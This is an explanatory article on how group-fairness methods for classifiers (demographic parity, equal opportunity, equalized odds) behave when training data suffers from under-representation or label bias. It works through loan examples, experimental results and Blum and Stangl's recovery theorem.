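# How pre-, in- and post-processing fairness methods hold up when training data is biased

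## What are group-fairness methods, and what can be wrong with their training data?

Group-fairness methods adjust a machine-learning classifier so that its decisions, or its mistakes, are similar across groups of people, such as men and women. They are meant for decisions like lending, hiring, university admission and bail, where a model learns from past cases to score new ones. Most of the methods learn from the same past cases as the model they correct. If those records leave out part of a group, or give some of its members the wrong outcome, the correction is also based on faulty data. Developers often cannot tell how faulty the data is, because they usually have no other records.

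### The classifier and the fairness criteria

A binary classifier predicts one of two labels for each person. In lending, the label is whether the applicant would repay. Repaying is the favourable, or positive, label (Y = 1), and defaulting is Y = 0. The prediction is written Ŷ, and a lender who follows the classifier approves everyone with Ŷ = 1. Many classifiers compute a score and predict positive if it is above a cut-off.

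The protected attribute, S, is the characteristic, such as sex, race or age, by which people are compared. Deleting it from the inputs does little good, because other features, called proxies, often predict it. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measured how well the remaining features predict the protected attribute in several standard datasets, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.93 for sex in Adult, a US census dataset about income, and 0.68 for ethnicity in Folktables, a newer census collection.

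In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 loan applicants, 600 belong to group A, the advantaged group (S = 1), and 400 to group B, the disadvantaged group (S = 0). Half of each group would repay, 300 in A and 200 in B, so the base rate, meaning the share of a group whose label is favourable, is 50% in both. Base rates are seldom equal in real data. In the Adult dataset, for example, 31% of the men and 11% of the women have the favourable label, an income above $50,000. But with equal base rates, any difference that appears later must come from the bias.

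Suppose a classifier approves 240 of A's 300 repayers and 60 of its 300 defaulters. In B, it approves 120 of the 200 repayers and 20 of the 200 defaulters. The true positive rate, which is the share of truly positive people whom the classifier predicts positive, is 80% in A and 60% in B. The false positive rate, which is the share of truly negative people whom it predicts positive, is 20% in A and 10% in B. The classifier is stricter with B, approving a smaller share of both its repayers and its defaulters.

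Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal shares of positive predictions:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1)

The classifier above approves 300 of 600 people in group A (50%) and 140 of 400 in group B (35%), so it misses demographic parity by 15 percentage points.

Equal opportunity looks only at people who deserve the favourable decision, and requires equal true positive rates:

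Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = 1)

Here the gap is 20 points. Equalized odds keeps that condition and adds a matching one for false positive rates:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S = 1)

Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023) average the two gaps into a single number in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, a large experiment on fairness methods with deliberately damaged training data. The example scores 15 points on this measure.

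Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they were dissatisfied with demographic parity. They pointed out that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates matched. When base rates really differ between groups, even a perfect predictor violates demographic parity, although it always satisfies equalized odds.

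That advantage comes with a drawback when the data is suspect. Anyone can check demographic parity from the predictions alone, but checking the other two criteria requires the true label, Y. In practice, people use the recorded label instead, which may be wrong.

### Where a method steps in

Researchers sort the methods by the stage at which they act. Many methods wrap or adjust an ordinary learner, called the base classifier, such as logistic regression.

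Pre-processing methods change the training data before training begins. A lender might count each group B borrower who repaid twice, so that these borrowers count more in training. This requires access to the data. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) note in *ABCFair*, a benchmark for comparing fairness methods, that an outside party cannot pre-process the data behind a classifier trained on private records. A firm that supplies a cleaned dataset also cannot promise that its customers' models will be fair.

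In-processing methods change the training procedure. Ordinary training minimizes errors on the training data. An in-processing method might also add a penalty that grows with the gap between the approval rates of A and B, so training may accept more errors to narrow that gap. These methods require control over training, which a bank that buys a finished scoring model doesn't have.

Post-processing methods change the finished model's predictions without changing the data or the training. The simplest example is a separate cut-off for each group, such as approving members of A above a score of 0.6 and members of B above 0.5. The bank with the bought-in model can do this, but it needs to know each applicant's group at the moment of decision, which raises privacy and sometimes legal problems. It also needs labelled records to choose the cut-offs. In Hardt and colleagues' version, the adjustment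 depends on how scores, groups and true outcomes are related, so faulty data can distort it even though it is made after training.

Researchers have studied in-processing the most. Of the 341 publications covered by the survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), 212 use in-processing, 123 pre-processing and 56 post-processing, with some counted more than once. Standard software toolkits offer all three, but Sharma and colleagues complain that they give little advice about which to pick when the data is biased.

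### Who is missing from the records

A dataset has under-representation bias when members of the disadvantaged group appear in it less often than they should. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a survey of teenage drug use that reaches only high-school students and so misses dropouts and the home-schooled. Under-representation can also arise because people decline to answer or to share their medical data, or because most analysts work with "found data" that somebody else gathered for another purpose.

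The problem is worse when a person's chance of entering the records depends on the outcome being predicted. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) suggests that strong candidates from a disadvantaged group may be scarce in the data for cultural reasons, or because they have other options. Sharma and colleagues adopt this paper's model of bias. Past decisions also filter the records. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) observes that a university learns whether a student gets good grades only if it admitted that student.

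Recording too many bad cases for a group can bias training data in much the same way as recording too few good ones. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration used a risk model to choose which recipients to audit, and falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The model's training data relied heavily on tips from citizens. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) think it plausible that people reported foreigners more readily than Dutch nationals for the same offence. If so, the data overrepresented fraud by non-Dutch residents and missed fraud by Dutch residents.

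Two parameters describe the under-representation of group B. A truly positive member of B stays in the training data with probability beta_pos, and a truly negative member with probability beta_neg. A value of 1 means no bias. Group A is unchanged.

If beta_pos = 0.5 and beta_neg = 1, an average of 100 of B's 200 repayers remain in the data, along with all 200 defaulters. Every remaining record is correct, but B's apparent base rate falls from one half to one third.

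Under-representation is uniform when beta_pos and beta_neg are equal. If both are 0.5, B keeps 100 repayers and 100 defaulters. There is less data about B, and its share of the dataset drops from 40% to 25%, but its apparent base rate is still 50%. Ceccon and colleagues study this uniform case, which resembles what people usually mean by "under-represented". Sharma and colleagues vary the two parameters separately, so most of their settings distort B's base rate as well as its head count. Both experiments are described as under-representation, but a finding about one may not hold for the other.

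### Who assigns the label

Label bias is a different fault, in which people are in the records but with the wrong outcome, and the errors go against one group. Ordinary label noise also makes recorded labels differ from the intended ones, but not systematically by group. Blum and Stangl give the example of a résumé-scoring system that learns from a prejudiced hiring manager's past ratings. Label bias can also arise without anyone being prejudiced when recording the data, as in Ceccon and colleagues' examples. Police patrol poorer neighbourhoods more and make more arrests there, which biases crime data against Black Americans. Patients with poor access to doctors go undiagnosed, so their records show them as healthy.

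Sometimes the label measures the wrong quantity. A widely used US healthcare algorithm treated the cost of a patient's care as a measure of the patient's need. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so at any given risk score, Black patients were sicker on average. Favier and colleagues consider this a clear example of label bias.

The parameter nu is the probability that a truly positive member of B is recorded as negative, so nu = 0 means no bias. No defaulter in B is recorded as a repayer, and no labels in A change. With nu = 0.5, half of B's 200 repayers are recorded as defaulters, leaving 100 recorded positives and 300 recorded negatives.

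| Bias in the training data | B: recorded positive | B: recorded negative | B: apparent base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| beta_pos = 0.5 | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| beta_pos = beta_neg = 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| nu = 0.5 | 100 | 300 | 25% |

Each of the three biased rows has 100 recorded positives, but the learner faces a different problem in each. With beta_pos = 0.5, the missing repayers are absent from the data. With nu = 0.5, they are recorded as defaulters, so one in three of B's recorded negatives is false. A learner looking for patterns among B's defaulters will therefore learn partly from 100 people who would have repaid.

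The two faults can occur together. Blum and Stangl's model applies the thinning first and then the mislabelling, so beta_pos = 0.5 and nu = 0.5 would leave B with 50 recorded positives and 250 negatives.

The model makes the simplifying assumption that a person's chance of being left out of the data or mislabeled depends only on their group and true label. An outstanding applicant from B is therefore as likely to be left out or mislabeled as a borderline one with the same true label. Favier and colleagues make the same assumption and say they do so to keep the mathematics manageable.

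### Biased training data, untouched test data

Experimenters can't measure how such bias affects a fairness method without knowing what the data would be without it, and real records don't provide that information. They therefore take an existing dataset, treat it as correct, and add bias to it themselves.

Sharma and colleagues split each dataset into a training part and a test part. They remove or relabel members of the disadvantaged group in the training part only, fit a fairness method to that part, and score it on the original test part. They try all 100 combinations of ten beta_pos and ten beta_neg values, each from 0.1 to 1, and separately try ten values of nu from 0 to 0.9. They repeat the procedure five times to average out chance. Since the test data never changes, a drop in a method's score between settings reflects the injected bias, apart from sampling variation. Ceccon and colleagues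 use the same design but also inject bias into the validation data, which developers use for tuning. That seems more realistic, because a developer with biased records would have no better data to tune on.

The untouched test set is essential. People usually split their data at random, and *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) points out that the test part is then likely to share the bias of the training part. In the loan example, suppose that nu = 0.5 in the test data too. Measured against the true labels for group B, a perfect classifier gets all 400 people right, and a classifier that refuses everybody gets 200 right. Measured against the recorded labels, the perfect classifier loses credit for the 100 repayers who are recorded as defaulters, so it scores 300 out of 400. The classifier that refuses everybody matches all 300 recorded negatives, so it also scores 300, and for any nu above 0.5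 it would score higher than the perfect one.

Under-representation in the test data is less misleading. With beta_pos = 0.5, a classifier that rejects everyone in group B scores 67% on that group instead of the 50% it would score on unbiased data, but a perfect classifier still scores 100%.

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, showed that biased test labels can reverse the apparent effect of fairness on accuracy. They treated the labels in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants from a Florida county, as correct and made a second set with bias added. They then trained classifiers that enforced fairness to different degrees and scored them against both sets. Fairer classifiers were less accurate on the biased labels, which is the trade-off that much of the literature reports, but more accurate on the unbiased ones. This second result held when the researchers had first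 sampled the data so that the groups had equal base rates. Without that step, enforcing fairness lowered accuracy when label bias was small and raised it only when the bias was large.

Some evidence also comes from real human bias. Defrance and colleagues used a dataset of 856 school students that includes both people's guesses about how each student would do and the actual results. They trained on the guesses. Methods that offered the better balance of accuracy and fairness when scored on the guesses did worse when scored on the results. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) used student labels from annotators whom the experimenters had primed against boys, and likewise found that competing methods wrongly looked better on the biased labels. Few datasets have both kinds of label, and most of those are small, so much of the evidence comes from injected bias instead.

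Test data described as "unbiased" is unbiased only in a narrow sense. Ceccon and colleagues say that theirs is a random sample of the original dataset, so it keeps whatever bias that dataset already had.

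## What do the two biases do to an ordinary classifier and its fairness measurements?

Biased training data leads to wrong measurements of some of the gaps that a fairness method tries to close, even for a classifier that treats both groups identically. The bias also changes the classifier, because an ordinary learner fits whatever labels it is given. These effects are easier to understand separately, starting with a finished classifier whose predictions stay fixed.

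### Measuring a fair classifier on biased data

Suppose the lender's classifier has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds. In group B it approves 160 of the 200 repayers and 40 of the 200 defaulters, which is half of the group. It also approves half of group A, so it satisfies demographic parity too.

With beta_pos = 0.5, half of B's repayers are missing from the data. Whether a repayer is missing doesn't depend on their features, so the classifier still approves 80% of those who remain, or 80 out of 100. It also still approves 40 of the 200 defaulters, none of whom are missing. The measured true and false positive rates are therefore correct. But the classifier now approves 120 of 300 people in B, so its share of positive predictions falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

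With nu = 0.5, nobody is missing, and the classifier still approves 200 of 400 people, including 80 of the 100 whom the data still records as repayers. Among the 300 recorded defaulters, it approves 40 of the 200 real defaulters and 80 of the 100 mislabelled repayers. All 120 of these approvals count as false positives, so the measured false positive rate doubles to 0.40, although the 80 approvals of repayers were correct.

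| Measured in group B | Unbiased data | beta_pos = 0.5 | nu = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 160/200 = 0.80 | 80/100 = 0.80 | 80/100 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 40/200 = 0.20 | 40/200 = 0.20 | 120/300 = 0.40 |
| Share of positive predictions | 200/400 = 0.50 | 120/300 = 0.40 | 200/400 = 0.50 |

For the general case, let p be B's true base rate, t the classifier's true positive rate in B and f its false positive rate there. Under-representation changes the measured share of positive predictions to

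(p × beta_pos × t + (1 − p) × beta_neg × f) / (p × beta_pos + (1 − p) × beta_neg)

Label bias changes the measured false positive rate to

((1 − p) × f + p × nu × t) / ((1 − p) + p × nu)

Both formulas are weighted averages of t and f. In the first, the weights are wrong only if beta_pos and beta_neg differ, so uniform under-representation distorts none of the three measurements. The second should not include t, and because t is greater than f for any useful classifier, label bias always makes the false positive rate look too high.

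Under-representation that depends on the label therefore distorts demographic parity, and label bias distorts equalized odds. Neither distorts equal opportunity, and Blum and Stangl show that the two combined don't either.

The two distortions push a correction in opposite directions. On the beta_pos data, B's approval rate is ten points lower than A's, so a method that enforces demographic parity approves more of B or fewer of A, although nothing needed correcting. On the mislabelled data, B's defaulters appear to get loans twice as often as A's, so a method that enforces equalized odds can hurt the group that the mislabelling already hurt. Even if the classifier rejected all of B's real defaulters, the 80 approved repayers with wrong labels would still produce a measured approval rate for B's defaulters of 80/300, or 27%, against 20% in A. To close the gap, the method has to turn away repayers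 in B or approve more defaulters in A.

Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, proved a related result for a lender who picks a separate score cut-off for each group. If the lender enforces demographic parity or equal true positive rates on data with label bias against B, the chosen cut-offs also satisfy that criterion on the true data. But the cut-offs are higher for both groups than they would be with correct labels, so the lender makes worse decisions and approves fewer people from each group. Equal false positive rates on the biased data do not carry over to the true data.

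They checked this on Adult and on German, a dataset of bank loans, by training classifiers under each criterion with increasing numbers of flipped labels. They then fitted a line to show how the violation on test data changed as more labels were flipped. The slope for equal false positive rates was 0.059 on Adult and 0.187 on German. The slopes for equal true positive rates were about a third as large, at 0.019 and 0.068. The slopes for demographic parity were slightly negative.

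Equal opportunity is robust here only because the errors fall on B's positives. If a lenient record-keeper had instead listed some of A's defaulters as repayers, A's recorded repayers would include those defaulters, which would distort the true positive rate. When Liao and Naghizadeh tested this case, the slope for equal true positive rates rose to 0.544 on Adult. It stayed near zero on German, which they attribute mainly to the small number of people available to mislabel. Someone choosing a criterion for its robustness therefore needs some idea of whose labels are wrong.

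### When the learner rejects the whole group

So far the classifier has stayed fixed. A learner trained on the biased data would produce a different one.

To minimize errors on the recorded labels, an ordinary learner predicts positive for a given kind of applicant if recorded positives outnumber recorded negatives among similar people. On correct data, this means approving anyone whose probability of repaying is above 50%. The biases move that bar for members of B, assuming that the learner can tell who they are. Under-representation moves it to

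beta_neg / (beta_pos + beta_neg)

and label bias moves it to

1 / (2 × (1 − nu))

When half of B's repayers are missing from the training data (beta_pos = 0.5), a member of B needs a 67% chance of repaying to get a loan. With nu = 0.2 the threshold is 62.5%, and with nu = 0.5 it is 100%, which nobody exceeds. Under-representation can also help B. If half of B's defaulters are missing instead, the threshold drops to 33%.

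Blum and Stangl study a simplified setting in which everyone the best possible rule would approve has the same chance of being truly positive, so the bar has an abrupt effect. In the loan example, that rule approves 200 members of B, of whom 160 repay. With beta_pos = 0.5, the data contains 80 recorded repayers and 40 recorded defaulters among these applicants, so the learner still approves them. With nu = 0.5, it contains 80 recorded repayers and 120 recorded defaulters. The best rule would then make 140 recorded errors in B, by approving the 120 recorded defaulters and rejecting 20 recorded repayers elsewhere in the group. Rejecting everyone in B produces only 100, so a learner that minimizes recorded errors rejects the whole group.

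The flip happens when

(1 − eta) × beta_pos × (1 − 2 × nu) < eta × beta_neg

where eta is the chance that a person's true label differs from the best rule's prediction, 0.2 in this example. Under-representation alone causes the flip when beta_pos falls below 0.25, and label bias alone does so when nu rises above 0.375. If outcomes were perfectly predictable (eta = 0), missing repayers could never cause it, given enough data, because the applicants whom the best rule approves would include no defaulters to outnumber the rest. Label bias would still cause it once nu passed 0.5.

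Real applicants vary in how likely they are to repay, so a rising approval threshold usually excludes the marginal ones first. It excludes everyone much sooner if mistakes are expensive. Liao and Naghizadeh simulated a lender using FICO credit scores and data on how often Black and white borrowers repay at each score. A bad loan cost ten times what a good one earned, so the lender would approve only people whose chance of repaying was above 10/11, or about 91%. Once more than 9% of a group's repayers have the wrong label, even someone certain to repay appears to fall below that threshold. In the simulation, the profit-maximizing rule rejected every Black borrower at fairly low levels of bias, while every fairness constraint they tried prevented this.

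The unconstrained lender's cut-off for white borrowers did not change. Liao and Naghizadeh point out that the lender has little financial reason to clean up its data if the mislabelled group is small.

### Removing people at random barely matters

Ceccon and colleagues measured what both biases do to ordinary models on seven real datasets. Five are tables: Adult, COMPAS, Folktables, German and Crime, which covers violent crime rates in US communities. The other two are medical image datasets, NIH (chest X-rays) and Fitzpatrick17k (photographs of skin conditions). The researchers used Adult twice, comparing people once by sex and once by marital status, which made eight comparisons in all.

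The researchers trained logistic regression, random forests and support vector classifiers on the tables, and neural networks on the images. None of the models included a fairness method or had the protected attribute as an input. To simulate under-representation, the researchers removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data, regardless of label. To simulate label bias, they flipped 20%, 80% or all of the group's positive labels to negative. They repeated each experiment ten times and left the test data unaltered.

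The table gives the equal-opportunity gap. Results for the tabular datasets are for logistic regression. The last column is the strength of the proxies.

| Dataset and attribute | No bias | 80% removed | All removed | 20% flipped | All flipped | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
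| Crime, ethnicity | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| NIH, sex | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| German, age | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| COMPAS, ethnicity | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Folktables, ethnicity | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

Removing 80% of the disadvantaged group hardly changed the gap in any comparison. Even removing the whole group produced a statistically significant increase in the gap in only two, Adult by sex and NIH. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the field overemphasizes under-representation in training data.

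Uniform removal doesn't change the group's base rate, so the approval threshold stays at 50%, which makes the result less surprising. The learner has less data about the group, but a fifth of the original amount was apparently enough in these datasets.

When the whole group is missing from the training data, the learner classifies its members with a rule learned from other people. How well that works depends on whether the same rule suits both groups. If it does, data from the advantaged group is enough, as Blum and Stangl note. On Adult, the rule did not suit women, whose true positive rate fell from 0.53 to 0.41 when they were left out. But when unmarried people were left out, their true positive rate rose from 0.29 to 0.37. Only 7% of them have a high income in this data, against 45% of married people, so a model trained only on married people probably predicts a high income for unmarried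 people more often.

### Flipping labels matters a great deal

When a fifth of women's positive labels were flipped, the gap on Adult rose from 0.08 to 0.21, the same as when all the women were missing. When all of those labels were flipped, it reached 0.55. Nearly all of the increase came from the fall in women's true positive rate, from 0.53 to 0.40 and then to 0.05, while men's stayed at about 0.6.

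A developer looking only at overall performance could easily miss this, because balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) fell only from 0.77 to 0.73.

In four of the eight comparisons, flipping 20% of the labels caused a statistically significant increase in the gap between the groups' true positive rates. Crime reached significance at 80% and German at 100%. With logistic regression, COMPAS and Folktables never did. On COMPAS, the gap barely moved because both rates fell together. With all labels flipped, the true positive rate dropped from 0.68 to 0.07 for Black defendants and from 0.85 to 0.22 for white defendants, so the model had almost stopped predicting that anyone would not reoffend. The support vector classifier's rate fell to zero for both groups, which counts as perfect equal opportunity even though the classifier identified none of the defendants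 who did not reoffend.

### Why proxies decide who is harmed

These models did not have the protected attribute as an input, so they could treat the groups differently only through proxies. The proxy strengths in the table are Ceccon and colleagues' sAUC scores, each of which is the chance that a second classifier, trained to predict the protected attribute, ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. The four comparisons with an sAUC above 0.9 had the four largest gaps when all labels were flipped. COMPAS and Folktables had the weakest proxies.

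To test whether the proxies were responsible, the researchers removed features from Adult and Folktables one by one, starting with the one most strongly correlated with the protected attribute. The lower the sAUC, the more slowly the gap grew as more labels were flipped. The change was larger on Adult, where the proxies were initially stronger.

Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, give the mathematical reason. A model that cannot tell which group a person belongs to has to learn an average of the groups' labels, weighted by how likely each group is given the person's features. If the features reveal nothing about the group, someone with a probability q of being truly positive appears in the data with a probability of

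q × (1 − nu × B's share of the data)

In the loan example with nu = 0.5, B makes up 40% of the data. If the learner can't identify B, an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying appears to have a 64% chance, whichever group they are in, and gets the loan. If the learner could identify B, it would estimate a 40% chance for the same applicant from B and reject them. When the features are only weak proxies for group membership, the bias is spread across both groups and may lower each estimate too little to change any decisions.

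COMPAS and Folktables probably gave such different results because the disadvantaged group makes up 40% of the COMPAS data, by Ceccon and colleagues' count, but only 11% of Folktables. If neither dataset had any proxies for group membership, flipping all of that group's positive labels would raise the true probability anyone needs for a positive prediction to about 83% in COMPAS but only 56% in Folktables. True positive rates did fall much less on Folktables, from 0.79 to 0.66 in the disadvantaged group and from 0.83 to 0.75 in the advantaged one.

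Jones and colleagues tested their account on medical images by mislabelling 25% of one group's positive cases, using eleven combinations of dataset and protected attribute. When a model's score for predicting the group was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly for either group. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost accuracy, and the other group mostly did not. They also warn that group-fairness measures can miss the harm when the groups are hard to tell apart, because performance falls for everyone. This warning applies to COMPAS, where the groups are hard to tell apart.

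The strength of the proxies may also depend on the label bias itself. Jones and colleagues found that networks trained on biased labels encoded information about the group, whereas networks trained on clean labels did not appear to use it. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that label bias makes groups easier to separate inside a network that outlines objects in images. This makes sense because knowing the group helps to predict a label that is wrong more often for one group, so a proxy that a model would otherwise ignore can become useful.

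### Cut-offs chosen on biased labels

A mammography experiment illustrates the distorted false positive rate. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognize dense breast tissue. They grouped the images by which of three manufacturers made the machine, and a model could tell these groups apart perfectly. In one group at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the less extreme of the two dense categories as not dense. They then chose the cut-off that gave an overall false positive rate of 10% on validation data.

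Mislabelling the Fujifilm images, 2.7% of the total, cut that group's true positive rate from 0.923 to 0.750, while the other two groups' rates changed by at most one percentage point. This is expected when a model can identify a small mislabelled group.

Hologic machines produced 89% of the images. When the researchers mislabelled training images from this group but chose the cut-off using correct validation labels, the group's true positive rate fell only from 0.915 to 0.898. When the validation labels had the same bias, it fell to 0.518. Positive cases that the model recognized but that were labelled negative counted as false positives, so a much stricter cut-off was needed to bring the measured false positive rate down to 10%. The group's real false positive rate was then about 1%. Much of the damage in this case came from choosing the cut-off with biased validation labels.

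This problem remained even when the model couldn't tell the groups apart. Stanley and colleagues also assigned the images to three groups at random and mislabelled one group. The true positive rates of all three groups stayed at about 0.91 with correct validation labels but fell to about 0.83 with biased ones.

### Is it better to leave a mislabelled group out?

Leaving out members of the disadvantaged group did little harm and mislabeling them did a lot, so Ceccon and colleagues tested whether a model would do better without any of the group's data. They flipped 20% of the group's positive labels, then compared training on all of the group's data with training on none of it. Leaving the group out gave a smaller equal-opportunity gap in six of the eight comparisons, all except NIH and COMPAS.

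These results seem to show that adding data with mildly biased labels often did not help the group. This is weaker than the paper's conclusion that omission may become preferable. Most of the differences were smaller than their standard deviations. On Adult by sex, for example, omission narrowed the gap by 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The clearest benefit was for marital status, at 0.13 with a standard deviation of 0.06, but omission had already narrowed that gap by 0.07 when the labels were correct.

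Ceccon and colleagues warn against treating their findings as "a blanket justification to neglect inclusion efforts". Because well-labelled data about disadvantaged groups is scarce, they recommend using it first to evaluate models, where it can reveal harm, and only then to train them. In their own experiment, they could measure how omission affected the group only because the test data included that group.

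The findings also don't cover removal that depends on the label. Removing 80% of women from Adult regardless of income left the gap at 0.09. If 80% of only the high-income women were removed, the classifier would predict a high income for a woman only when her actual probability of having one exceeded 83%, instead of 50%, so there is no reason to expect the gap to stay at 0.09.

Sharma and colleagues varied the two removal rates separately and report that plain logistic regression stayed "relatively stable" under both under-representation and label bias. That is hard to reconcile with the gap that rose from 0.08 to 0.55 on Adult. They may have called logistic regression stable partly by comparison with the fairness methods in the same experiment, several of which had far more scattered results. Another possible reason is that their most detailed results are for COMPAS, where Ceccon and colleagues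 found that the gap hardly changed while the true positive rates of both groups collapsed.

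## When can a fairness constraint undo the bias?

A fairness constraint limits which classifiers a learner may choose. This can only lower accuracy or leave it unchanged when the data is correct, but it can raise accuracy when the data is biased, because the classifier with the fewest recorded errors may be a poor one that the constraint rules out. For example, under equal opportunity, a learner that rejects everyone in group B would have to reject everyone in group A too. That would usually add more recorded errors in A than rejecting everyone in B avoids.

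Blum and Stangl worked out when a fairness constraint allows full recovery, meaning that a learner that sees only biased data still chooses the Bayes optimal classifier, the one with the lowest possible error on the true distribution. When a constraint achieves this, nobody has to estimate how biased the data is.

### What Blum and Stangl assume

Each group has its own best rule for predicting the label. The two rules may use the features differently, but each approves the same share of its group and has the same error rate, eta, which is below one half. Everyone whom the best rule approves has probability 1 − eta of being truly positive, and everyone whom it rejects has probability eta. The two groups therefore have equal base rates, and the best rules satisfy equal opportunity, equalized odds and demographic parity on the true data.

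The learner has unlimited data and can tell which group a person belongs to, either directly or from other features. Group B makes up a share r of the population. The bias depends only on a person's group and true label, as in the model with beta_pos, beta_neg and nu.

Blum and Stangl concede that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings. They defend the assumption by pointing to certain crimes that different groups commit at about the same rate but are arrested for at very different rates.

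### The theorem

Suppose the learner considers only classifiers that satisfy equal opportunity on the biased data, and picks the one with the fewest recorded errors. Blum and Stangl prove that it picks the best rules if two inequalities hold:

r × (eta × beta_neg − (1 − eta) × (1 − 2 × nu) × beta_pos) < (1 − r) × (1 − 2 × eta)

r × (eta × (1 − 2 × nu) × beta_pos − (1 − eta) × beta_neg) < (1 − r) × (1 − 2 × eta)

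In both inequalities, the left side describes group B and the right side describes group A. The upper inequality holds if recorded positives outnumber recorded negatives among the people the best rules approve, counting both groups together. The lower one holds if recorded negatives outnumber recorded positives among the people the best rules reject.

An ordinary learner that knows each person's group can judge B by B's records alone. Equal opportunity links the decisions for the two groups, so A's correct records can make up for B's faulty ones. In the loan example with nu = 0.5, the best rule for B approves 80 recorded repayers and 120 recorded defaulters, which is why the ordinary learner rejected the whole group. The best rule for A approves 240 repayers and 60 defaulters. Together, the two rules approve 320 recorded repayers and 180 recorded defaulters, so the constrained learner recovers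 the best rules. The constraint raises the value of nu above which the learner fails from 0.375 to about 0.94.

The theorem holds under even more bias when group B is small and the labels are predictable. If B makes up at most a quarter of the population and eta is below one third, both inequalities hold for any beta_pos and beta_neg above zero and any nu below 1. The same is true if B makes up at most a third and eta is below one quarter.

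Outside its limits, the constraint makes the classifier worse. If the left side of the upper inequality exceeds the right, the classifier with the fewest recorded errors under equal opportunity rejects everybody, including all of group A. If the left side of the lower inequality exceeds the right, the classifier with the fewest recorded errors approves everybody.

### A worked case

Suppose eta = 1/3, beta_pos = 1/3 and r = 1/4, with no label bias and none of B's defaulters missing. Of 720 applicants, 540 are in group A and 180 are in group B, and the best rules approve half of each group. In B, 60 of the 90 people approved would repay, as would 30 of the 90 rejected. Only a third of these repayers remain in the training data, 20 from those approved and 10 from those rejected.

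| Group and best rule's decision | Recorded repayers | Recorded defaulters |
|---|---|---|
| A, approved | 180 | 90 |
| A, rejected | 90 | 180 |
| B, approved | 20 | 30 |
| B, rejected | 10 | 60 |

On this data, the best rules approve 120 defaulters and reject 100 repayers, for a total of 220 recorded errors. An ordinary learner instead rejects everyone in B and keeps the best rule for A, because that makes only 210 recorded errors.

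Equal opportunity forbids this choice, because the true positive rate would be 180/270, or two thirds, in A and zero in B. The best rules are still allowed, since their rate in B is 20/30, also two thirds. A learner that rejects all of B must now reject all of A as well, which produces 300 recorded errors. Approving everybody produces 360, and the best rules produce only 220. Both inequalities hold, since their left sides are 1/36 and −5/36 and their right sides are 1/4.

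### Why no other classifier does better

The theorem covers all classifiers, not just the few compared in the worked case. Blum and Stangl begin their proof by showing that the best rules satisfy equal opportunity on the biased data, which holds because neither bias distorts the measured true positive rate.

Any competitor differs from the best rule in a group by rejecting people the rule approves, approving people the rule rejects, or both. If it does both, Blum and Stangl correct some of each in a ratio that keeps the true positive rate unchanged. With eta = 1/3, they reject two people the competitor wrongly approved for each person they approve whom it wrongly rejected. Each of the two newly rejected people has a one-third chance of being positive, and the newly approved person has a two-thirds chance, so the expected number of approved positives stays the same. The classifier now approves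 fewer negatives, so it makes fewer recorded errors. They repeat this until only one kind of difference is left in each group.

Equal opportunity then requires the competitor to depart from the best rules in the same way in both groups. It either rejects some share of the people they approve or approves some share of the people they reject, and that share is the same in A and B. Its recorded errors change linearly with the share, so they must be lowest when the share is 0 or 1. The only candidates are therefore the best rules, rejecting everybody and approving everybody. The two inequalities are the conditions for the best rules to have fewer recorded errors than the other two.

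### Equalized odds and reweighting

Blum and Stangl compared equal opportunity with two other interventions. In the table, the two constraints recover only when the theorem's inequalities hold.

| Intervention | Under-representation | Label bias | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity constraint | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers |
| Equalized odds constraint | Recovers | Fails | Fails |
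| Reweighting group B | Recovers | Recovers | Fails |

Equalized odds fails under label bias because group B's inflated false positive rate makes the best rules appear to violate the constraint, so the learner may not choose them.

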